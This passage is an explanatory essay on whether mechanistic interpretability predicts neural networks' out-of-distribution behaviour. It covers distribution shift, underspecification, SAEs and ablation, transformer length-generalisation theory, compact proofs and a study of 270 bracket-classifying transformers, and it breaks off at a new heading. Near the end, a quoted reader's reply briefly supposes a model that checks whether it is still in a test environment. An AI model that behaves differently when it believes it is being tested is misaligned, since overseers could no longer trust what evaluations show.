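# Does understanding how a model works inside predict how it behaves out of distribution?

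## What it means for an explanation to predict

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to restate the inner computations of neural networks as algorithms a person can follow. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network reproduces the examples it receives. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm down, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) follow the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. A mechanistic explanation of a trained model therefore describes the internal steps by which it computes its output.

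Developers usually test a network on data from the same source as its training examples. A good score supports expectations about more data of that kind, but little else. Understanding the network's mechanism might also help predict how it behaves on other kinds of data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares this goal to the tolerances that come with a well-understood instrument, which specify the conditions under which it may fail. The paper also observes that interpretability researchers seldom test whether their explanations predict behavior on unseen data. They usually test whether they can predict the effects of altering the network's internals, and success at that need not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

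### Data in and out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs in some stated way. The difference needs to be stated because data can be unfamiliar in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. The detector could encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its designers planned for, or a rare European sign, which they did plan for but which may appear too rarely in the training images for the network to learn it.

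Statisticians describe a data source as a joint distribution over inputs x and correct outputs y. They factor it as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y | x) describes which outputs go with it. If only p(x) changes, the result is covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night, when contrast and brightness differ but the correct label for a stop sign is the same. If p(y | x) changes, the same input calls for a different output, as when a new virus changes the most likely diagnosis for a familiar set of symptoms. This is concept shift in the narrow sense used in *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024), though some authors use the term for any distribution shift.

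Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to separate than the algebra suggests. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the standard definition of concept shift breaks down where the training data have no coverage. For inputs that the training source never produces, its p(y | x) can take any value, so the measured difference between the old and new relations is arbitrary. Their fix pairs each new input mainly with nearby training inputs and compares the outputs across the pairs. The problem matters more for forecasting than the fix does, because the training data don't determine the right answer outside their coverage, but the network still gives an answer that depends on its mechanism.

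Models that act or simulate step by step can also push themselves into new states. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied language models that repair software over as many as 80 turns, with each input including all earlier turns. Small departures from the expert demonstrations compound and lead the agent into situations the demonstrations never contained, and the agent's divergence from the expert grew as a run went on. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, class this as covariate shift, made worse by feedback between decisions and inputs. That is formally right, but the new distribution depends on the model, so a forecaster can't specify it without running the model or knowing how it responds to its own mistakes. Ordinary testing hides the problem because a test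 that supplies the true state at every step never exposes the model to the consequences of its errors, as *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) points out.

### Two models with the same record

Two models can agree on all the data anyone has and still disagree about the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show this with a textbook model of an epidemic. A population of size N divides into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people, and infections follow

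dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D the average duration of infection. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so S ≈ N and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal that difference but neither of its terms.

In the epidemic model, a transmission rate of β = 0.3 per day with an infectious period of D = 10 days gives the same early growth rate, 0.2 per day, as β = 1.2 with D = 1, so the early curves coincide. The peak share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln r)/r, where r = βD, which is about 30 per cent for the first pair and 1.5 per cent for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, their starting value for D determined which pair they got, and predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

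"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well in distribution. The paper also finds this in real data, using 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Each model used a different selection of variants from clusters of near-duplicates. The models all did about equally well on British participants, but their scores varied widely on non-British participants. A model's scores on the two groups were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.135).

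Some OOD failures are different. D'Amour and colleagues give the contrasting example of a skin-lesion classifier that came to rely on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they suspect. The ink helps on the training data, so any network that does as well as possible there will use it, and anyone who knows about the ink can forecast the failure without looking inside the network. Inspecting a particular network adds most when the data and training recipe don't determine the outcome. Inspection is easy in the epidemic model, where the peak follows from the values of β and D. A neural network may have billions of weights, and none is labelled with a meaning such as "duration of infection".

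### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have several substitutes for reading off β and D. Most work on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Attention patterns are a feature of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which process text as a sequence of small units called tokens.

| Kind of explanation | How researchers obtain it |
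|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Run inputs through a transformer and record how much weight each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, gives to each token |
| Circuit | Disable connections one by one and keep the small set of components that the task turns out to need |
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to read some property from the activations |
| SAE feature | Train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, then see which inputs switch each feature on |
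| Attribution score | Estimate from gradients or small perturbations how much each input element or internal component contributed to an output |
| Linearised response | Differentiate the outputs with respect to the inputs around a chosen state, which yields a matrix of sensitivities |
| Extracted equation | Search for a short formula that reproduces what the network, or a part of it, computes |

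SAEs were developed because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the method. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector h = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a decoder rebuilds x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term encourages faithful reconstruction and the second encourages using few features. Ideally each feature then has one meaning, but the features may not include the concept a researcher cares about.

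Some of these methods explain more about a model than others. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on climate models, distinguishes knowing that a model passes a test, knowing which inputs its outputs depend on, and knowing which component is responsible for a given behaviour. Attribution scores for inputs provide only the second kind of knowledge, and not always reliably. The paper cites interviews in which 84 per cent of practitioners had encountered methods that disagreed with one another. An equation fitted to a whole network's outputs has the same limit, since it may match those outputs without matching how the network computes them.

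The standard way to check whether a component matters is ablation, which means removing or neutralising it and seeing what changes. A researcher can set its activation to zero, replace it with its average over a dataset, or swap in the activation from a different input. Cirillo and colleagues swapped activations in a network that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one early module with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and it changed its answer.

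Ablation shows a component's causal influence on the inputs tested. Cirillo and colleagues caution that a component with a decisive role on one set of inputs may have almost none on another, so an explanation, like the model it explains, may fail out of distribution. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which every doctor in a translation model's training data is male, every male person is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine article. The neuron might stand for "doctor" or for "male", and ablation on this data cannot show which, because both readings fit every example. The two readings imply different behavior for a female doctor, which is the case someone worried about bias needs to predict.

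### Forecast, flag, edit and after-the-fact explanation

A forecast is a statement about OOD behaviour made from the model and ID data alone, before the OOD test. If the forecast is correct, the explanation has identified something in the network that holds beyond the data used to find it. The explanation need not be causally correct to do this. Li and colleagues studied small networks that classify strings of brackets and found attention patterns that predicted which rule a network would follow, even where ablation showed that the pattern worked against that rule.

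A flag is a judgement that a specific output is probably wrong, made after the model has processed the new input. Flagging an error requires less from an explanation than predicting it in advance, because the activations for that input are already available. Accurate flags show that errors leave a detectable trace inside the network. They help someone decide whether to rely on an answer, but they don't identify in advance which inputs the model will get wrong.

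An edit is a change to a model's weights, activations or inputs that someone chooses because of an explanation. If behaviour changes as intended, the edited part causally influences that behaviour on the inputs tested. The result does not show how the unedited model would behave on new data. The edits closest to forecasts are inputs designed to trigger a specific failure, because the designer must predict what the network will do before testing it.

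An after-the-fact explanation accounts for a success or failure that is already known. It may well be correct, but it may also be one of many explanations that fit the known result equally well. The only way to test whether it predicts is to use it to forecast a new case.

### Three questions for every case

A reported success is stronger evidence if the forecast came before the outcome was known, beat a method that takes less effort, and used knowledge of the trained network rather than only of the system that the network imitates.

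Philosophers dispute whether it should matter that a hypothesis was proposed before the evidence was known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Patrick Maher's example of two people who both predict that the hundredth toss of a coin will be heads. One has watched the first 99 tosses and recites the results, while the other predicted all 99 correctly. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth prediction more, and Maher's reason is that 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method. John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction "altogether imaginary" because hypotheses proposed in advance tend to have independent grounds, and it is those grounds that support them. On a middle view, what matters is whether someone built the hypothesis to fit the evidence, whatever the date. That is the useful test in interpretability,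 because a large network has thousands of internal quantities and some will correlate with any known result by chance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that reliance on intuition had produced illusory progress in the field, and Lee and colleagues still found in 2026 that many mechanistic claims fell short of the standard.

Even a correct forecast made in advance adds nothing if a simpler method gives the same answer. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) therefore requires predictions from a mechanism to differ from those of a reasonable baseline. Simple baselines include the model's own confidence, its in-distribution accuracy, its training settings, and a small trial on the new data. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition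 in which entrants receive an olympiad problem that a model has solved and must judge from the model's internals whether it would still succeed on systematically altered versions. In a trial on one model, a probe judged correctly 58 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A classifier that used confidence signals from the model's reasoning, and needed no account of the mechanism, reached 69 per cent. The margins of error overlap (7.5 and 10 points), so the ranking is tentative, but the probe showed no advantage over the simpler method.

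Many comparisons of this sort use AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When a method scores each output by how likely it is to be wrong, AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. The measure ignores how common errors are, so a high value can overstate how useful a method is. A detector that catches 90 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of correct outputs ranks well, but if one output in a hundred is wrong, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

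A forecaster who reads β and D off a fitted epidemic model can work out what the model will predict for next month, but cannot tell from those values alone what the epidemic will do. Epidemiologists narrow down the parameters with outside evidence on how long patients stay infectious and how often people meet, which is knowledge of the disease rather than of the fitted model. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan) draws a related distinction between how a model works inside and how well evidence links it to the phenomenon it represents. Philosophers still argue about that link, most recently in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026).

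The distinction between understanding a network and understanding the system it models is easy to overlook in climate science and physics, where that system has well-known equations. Someone who expects a network to fail in a warmer climate because the air will hold more moisture than in any training example is reasoning about the atmosphere. The same warning would apply to every network trained on those data, however it works inside. Much of the evidence from climate emulators, which are networks trained to reproduce all or part of a climate simulation, and from networks that enforce physical equations rests on knowledge of the system being modeled.

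## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

Some of a model's behavior on unfamiliar data can be predicted without looking inside the trained model, because the type of model limits what it can output. A random forest is the simplest case. It averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to match an input to a small group of training examples, then outputs the average of their values. An average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it, so a forest trained on house prices from £100,000 to £900,000 cannot predict a price of £1 million. Similarly, a forest that emulates the atmosphere cannot predict values above the highest in its training data, even in a warmer climate.

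### Straight lines beyond the training data

ReLU networks have no such ceiling, but along any straight line that leaves the training data, their output eventually changes at a constant rate. This is because each ReLU unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the whole network computes a function with finitely many linear pieces, and the line eventually enters a last piece and stays in it.

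Suppose a network has learned to approximate x² between −2 and 2 with straight segments joined at the integers. Its error inside that interval is at most 0.25. The last segment runs from (1, 1) to (2, 4), with slope 3. If that segment continues, the network outputs 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. At x = 100 it outputs 298, and the true value is 10,000.

The "if" matters, because knowing that the pieces are finite in number doesn't tell anyone where the last one starts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly the straightening happens for a two-layer ReLU network f. Take a direction v from the origin and a point tv along it. As t grows,

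[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v

for any step h > 0, where β_v is a constant slope, and the difference from β_v falls below ε once t is of order 1/ε. The proof assumes training with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. Finite networks of various depths and widths behaved similarly in experiments. Straight lines fitted to their outputs outside the training range always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

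These networks should therefore fail to extrapolate most curved functions, and in the experiments they did fail on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They can extrapolate a linear target, but only if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training data rose sharply.

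Here, a straight line can be predicted from the architecture alone, but predicting "28" also requires the slope, which depends on the trained network. Finding the slope doesn't require interpreting the network, since anyone can calculate it by evaluating the network at two distant points.

Graph neural networks seem to be an exception. They apply small ReLU networks to the nodes and edges of a graph and combine the results from neighbouring nodes, and some of them find shortest paths in graphs much larger than any they trained on. The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm solves that problem by repeating the update

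d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to node u within k steps and w(v, u) is the length of an edge. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the ReLU parts only have to learn an addition, which is linear. If the architecture sums over neighbours, as is more common, the ReLU parts must learn the minimum as well, and Xu and colleagues found that such networks extrapolated poorly. So the exception obeys the same theorem. It also depends on a designer who knows which operation the problem needs, and that is knowledge of the target system.

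### Transformers on longer inputs

The best-developed theory for transformers concerns length generalization, where a model trained on short inputs has to do the same task on longer ones. It grew out of RASP, a programming language whose operations mimic a transformer's, so a short RASP program describes a computation that a transformer can easily represent.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, restricted RASP to operations they expected transformers to learn as well as represent. Programs in the restricted language, RASP-L, can compare positions in the input and step to the next or previous one, but they can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the midpoint. The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length,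 a simple RASP-L program must express the solution, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at twice the training length |
| Copy a string of distinct symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
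| Copy a string with repeated symbols | None found | Failure |
| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance at five or more extra symbols |
| Parity: decide whether the number of 1s is even | None found | No better than chance at five or more extra symbols |
| Add, with labelled digits and the answer in reverse order | Yes | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training beyond 40 |
| Parity, with labelled digits and a written running tally | Yes | Most runs perfect at length 50 after training beyond 35 |

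Earlier work had already reported the failures on addition and parity, so the conjecture explains those after the fact. The redesigned versions are better evidence, because Zhou and colleagues built them to have simple programs and then checked whether generalisation followed. However, other researchers had already noticed that writing the answer in reverse made addition easier. A less obvious prediction was that writing out intermediate steps, which usually helps, would make the model worse at finding the most frequent symbol in a string. The steps that look natural to a person need a more complicated program for this task, and performance did get worse when the model used them.

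Failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) addresses this with C-RASP, a precisely defined language in which such proofs are possible. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that satisfy some condition, adds, subtracts and compares those counts, and combines the results with logical operations. For example, it can decide whether a string contains more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the counts. Parity depends on the remainder when a count is divided by two, and Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes it, even with some information about position.

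They also proved a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner picks a transformer that handles inputs up to length n, reproduces the task perfectly up to length n/2, and comes within 1/n of the lowest possible score on a measure of complexity. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then for every n above some N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. This holds because the complexity measure leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one eventually fails on a training input and is ruled out.

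Real training uses a sample of inputs and doesn't minimise that measure. The theorem also gives no value for N₀. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a related doubt about RASP programs in general, suggesting that a short program may not be easy to learn because large, randomly initialised transformers probably mix many computations chaotically.

The forecasts nevertheless did well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Results on eight algorithmic tasks matched the theory. They then took 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. Standard measures of a language's complexity predicted these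 results much less well. The test is weaker because the languages came from a benchmark on which transformers had already shown mixed results, and because the researchers searched through training settings until one worked well at lengths up to 100. The results therefore describe a favourable setup more than an arbitrary trained network.

Later work has made the theory more precise and also found a gap in it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. The procedure can separate languages that look almost identical. For example, transformers generalise very differently on strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa than on strings built from ab and aabb. Across a broad set of languages, the C-RASP criterion again predicted generalisation better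 than existing classifications.

The capped parity task is to recognise strings with an even number of a's and no more than k of them. A C-RASP program exists for any fixed k, so the theory predicts that transformers will succeed, but they fail at k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the amount of data required. It proves that for two restricted forms of C-RASP, the number of training strings that suffices grows at most exponentially with the size of the program. The program for capped parity grows with k, so the bound is exponential in k, and even 2⁵⁰ is about a million billion strings. Checking only whether a string has more than k a's takes a program whose size grows with the logarithm of k, which reduces the bound to a polynomial. Transformers did generalise much better on tasks like this. The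 explanation is plausible, but an upper bound shows only how much data is enough, not that a transformer needs that much. For C-RASP as a whole, there is no computable bound on the necessary training length.

All of this theory is about architectures and tasks. Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological" and don't claim that trained weights resemble the compiled program. The forecast also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers do better on copying, parity and addition when they repeat the same layers as often as the problem requires. For a given architecture and task, the conjecture gives the same forecast for every training run, but on reformatted addition and parity, most runs generalised perfectly and some didn't. Predicting which runs will generalise requires other information, and the trained weights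 are an obvious place to look for it.

### Many explanations for one network

Inspecting a network's weights does not guarantee a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough that they could enumerate its circuits. They found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly, and logic gates could be assigned to the units in an average of 536 ways per circuit. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

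The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Language models might show a different pattern from these toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at scale to show why.

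This matters for forecasting if the explanations disagree on new inputs. The formulas a + b − 2ab and (a − b)² both compute XOR when a and b are 0 or 1, but at a = 2 and b = 0, the first gives 2 and the second gives 4. Both formulas fit the familiar data, as do both readings of the neuron that might stand for "doctor" or "male". The network's full set of weights determines a single output for the new input, but a circuit leaves out some of those weights. Two circuits that leave out different weights can give the same output on every familiar input and different outputs on a new one.

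An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful for prediction, as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about the new data. A forecaster who has several explanations can check whether they do. If the predictions differ, the evidence that could show which explanation is right comes from the OOD test that the forecast was supposed to precede.

Comparing networks may be easier than identifying what each one computes. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and generated 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy could hardly separate them. A score based on the similarity of their internal representations separated them better, averaging 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers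 and 0.01 between those and the two that count duplicates. A high score might justify using one network's out-of-distribution behaviour to predict another's, provided that the similarity holds beyond the inputs used to measure it.

### Proofs about a stated distribution

An explanation can also support a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The mechanism is simple. An attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. The aim is to turn this account into a guaranteed minimum b for the network's accuracy:

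E over (l, t) drawn from D of [f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the network, t an input, l its correct label, D the distribution of inputs, and f equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Checking all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. A shorter proof, which takes about 2²⁵ operations, certifies 95.31 per cent. It splits the network into its separate paths and shows that sequences with at most three distinct numbers cover all the rest. Proofs that use the whole explanation need only 2²¹ operations, but the best of them certifies about 70 per cent. The bound drops because a proof must allow for the worst case in every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The reduction in computation is much larger on bigger problems. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, exhaustive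 checking would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the intermediate method certified 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes.

This guarantee covers inputs that nobody has tried, but the bound is for a specified distribution D. Gross and colleagues took D to be uniform, with every sequence equally likely. A bound of 95.31 per cent allows errors on 4.69 per cent of sequences, or nearly 790,000, and a new source could draw its inputs entirely from those. If no sequence is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under D, the error rate is at most c × 4.69 per cent. At c = 5 the bound allows an error rate of 23 per cent, and above about c = 21 it no longer limits the error rate at all. The method works for other distributions, but someone has to specify each one first and compute a new bound.

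The explanation behind the proof can be more useful here than the proof itself. Gross and colleagues found that the copying step was reliable only for numbers above roughly 6. This hardly matters under uniform sampling, because fewer than one sequence in 5,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers. But if a user's inputs are all small, they fall where errors are most likely. A mechanistic explanation should make this kind of forecast possible, though the forecast identifies a risk, not an error rate.

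The proofs are hard to scale to larger models. Small errors in the account of each component can combine in many ways, and a proof that assumes the worst combination soon guarantees nothing. By 2026 researchers had obtained useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition and related group operations, but they still wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main obstacle to proofs for larger models.

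Other work aims for guarantees close to a single input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked whether the SAE features most active on a sentence stay most active when synonyms replace its words. They retrained an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model, to make such proofs easier. Even so, they could prove that a feature would stay in the top 20 for only two or three of the original 20. Part of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of single-synonym replacements. If an explanation can change this much between near-paraphrases, applying it to more distant inputs requires separate evidence.

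### Whether anything short of running the model will do

A broader objection is that some systems have no shortcut for predicting their behavior. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no such calculation exists, so the only way to learn its future state is to run it through all the intermediate steps. An irreducible system isn't necessarily random, and may follow simple, fully known rules.

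The online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Ecosystems are often hard to predict because their many parts interact and create new situations for one another. The essay argues that large neural networks resemble biological systems more than astronomical ones, and that an agent acting in a rich environment has the same features that make ecosystems unpredictable. If so, even with a complete description of the agent and its surroundings, there is no faster way to predict what the agent will do than to run it in those surroundings. Researchers might still explain each surprise afterwards, as ecologists do, without getting better at predicting the next one.

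The essay argues by analogy and claims only that irreducibility is plausible. It also allows that coarse forecasts can work where detailed ones fail. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure follow a simple law. An ecologist may not know which tree will fill a gap in a forest but can still predict roughly which species the forest will contain. The essay says such forecasts are likely to come from general models such as game theory and to be correspondingly narrow in scope.

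A reader's reply beneath the essay accepts all of this but disputes what it means for interpretability. Nobody can predict the individual moves of AlphaZero, the chess program, without running it. But someone who inspected a network and found that it searches through possible continuations, and rates positions highly when it is clearly winning, could reasonably make the coarse prediction that it would play well. Similarly, finding that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment might support a coarse prediction about its behavior. The essay's author agreed that detailed predictions were infeasible and remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse ones.

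The reply seems right that irreducibility does not rule out such forecasts. The length-generalisation results are a modest example, since they predict that a transformer will fail on long parity problems but not its answer to any one of them. The chess example also shows how much a coarse forecast can leave open. A search procedure works on any position, but it relies on the network's ratings, which come from training. Finding the procedure doesn't tell us whether those ratings remain accurate in positions unlike any the network has seen, which is itself an OOD question.

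## Hundreds of small models trained on an ambiguous task

Li and colleagues tested whether looking inside trained networks could distinguish training runs for which theory makes the same prediction. They trained 270 small transformers on a task that two different rules solve equally well, then checked whether each network's attention patterns on familiar data predicted which rule it would apply to unfamiliar data.

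### One training set, two rules

Each network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and labels it true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to match. The difference is easiest to see with a running count, the depth at position j:

d(j) = o(j) − c(j),

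where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to that position. A string of length n passes the equal-count rule if d(n) = 0. It passes the nesting rule if d(n) = 0 and d(j) never falls below zero. A position with negative depth is a violation.

| String | Depth at each position | Equal count | Nested | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training and ID test |
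| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | Training and ID test |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Training and ID test |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | OOD test only |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | OOD test only |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can label all of them correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. The OOD test consists of 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy by the nesting rule, so a network that counts perfectly scores 0 per cent. This choice is only a convention, since the training data fit both rules equally well.

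The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The largest networks had about 153,000 weights. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on in-distribution data.

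### The rules the networks learned

The networks behaved differently from one another on the OOD strings. Sixty-six accepted every string, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90 per cent of the strings, but only three of them rejected every string. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, and three-layer networks varied the most. Changing only the random starting weights or data order could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

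Eighteen one-layer networks followed neither rule and instead accepted every OOD string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They can't have labelled ID strings this way, because the shortcut would wrongly accept half of the false ones and score about 75 per cent. So these networks used a much cruder procedure on OOD strings than on ID strings.

Li and colleagues attribute the shortcut to a leftover, or "vestigial", circuit. On their account, the network develops a first-symbol circuit early in training and later learns to suppress it, but the suppression works only on ID data. Two observations support this. The shortcut survived in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay and in no other networks, and weight decay tends to remove circuits that are no longer needed. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase. At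 saved points during training where their OOD accuracy was between 54 and 56 per cent, they almost always judged strings by their first bracket. This evidence is behavioural, so it makes the leftover circuit plausible but doesn't show which components form it.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

Each network gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that marker to each bracket. A head tracks depth on a string if every violation receives more attention than every other position, or if every violation receives less. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

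Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise attends more to positions without violations. Among networks with hierarchical heads on in-distribution data, 81 per cent had sign-matching heads, 9 per cent had violation-detecting heads, and 8 per cent had both.

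A network with at least one hierarchical head on ID data is forecast to apply the nesting rule OOD. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the OOD strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, probably because a transformer can also check nesting with almost uniform attention. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. The absence of the head does not distinguish the one-layer networks that count from the 18 that use the first bracket.

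The training settings alone might predict which rule a network learns, since the number of layers and the weight decay strongly affect it. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on networks not used to fit them. The first was the hierarchical-head rule. The second was a random forest that used five generic attention statistics defined without reference to nesting, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The third used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The scores below are AUC-ROC values for ranking nesting networks above the others.

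| Predictor | Random held-out bracket networks | Bracket networks from an unseen setting | Question-formation networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 | Not applicable: all share one setting |

In the random splits, the training settings predicted behaviour better than either attention-based predictor. Random splits favour the settings because the 150 networks available for fitting, out of 270, included on average about 17 with the same number of layers and the same weight decay as a held-out network. When the researchers held out all 30 networks that shared a setting, the settings-only predictor fell almost to chance, while the attention-based predictors kept some of their predictive value. The case for looking inside a network is therefore strongest when no similar networks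 have been tested.

The head rule has no clear advantage over the five generic statistics. Its benefit is that a person can explain why it should work and apply it without fitting anything to OOD results. But the researchers chose its definition while studying this population, and the held-out tests don't correct for that. The comparison also leaves out an easier method. Anyone who knows enough to look for heads that track nesting could write a string such as `())(` and run the network on it. The forecast would be more useful if the distinguishing inputs were hard to construct or the candidate rules were unknown.

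### From brackets to English questions

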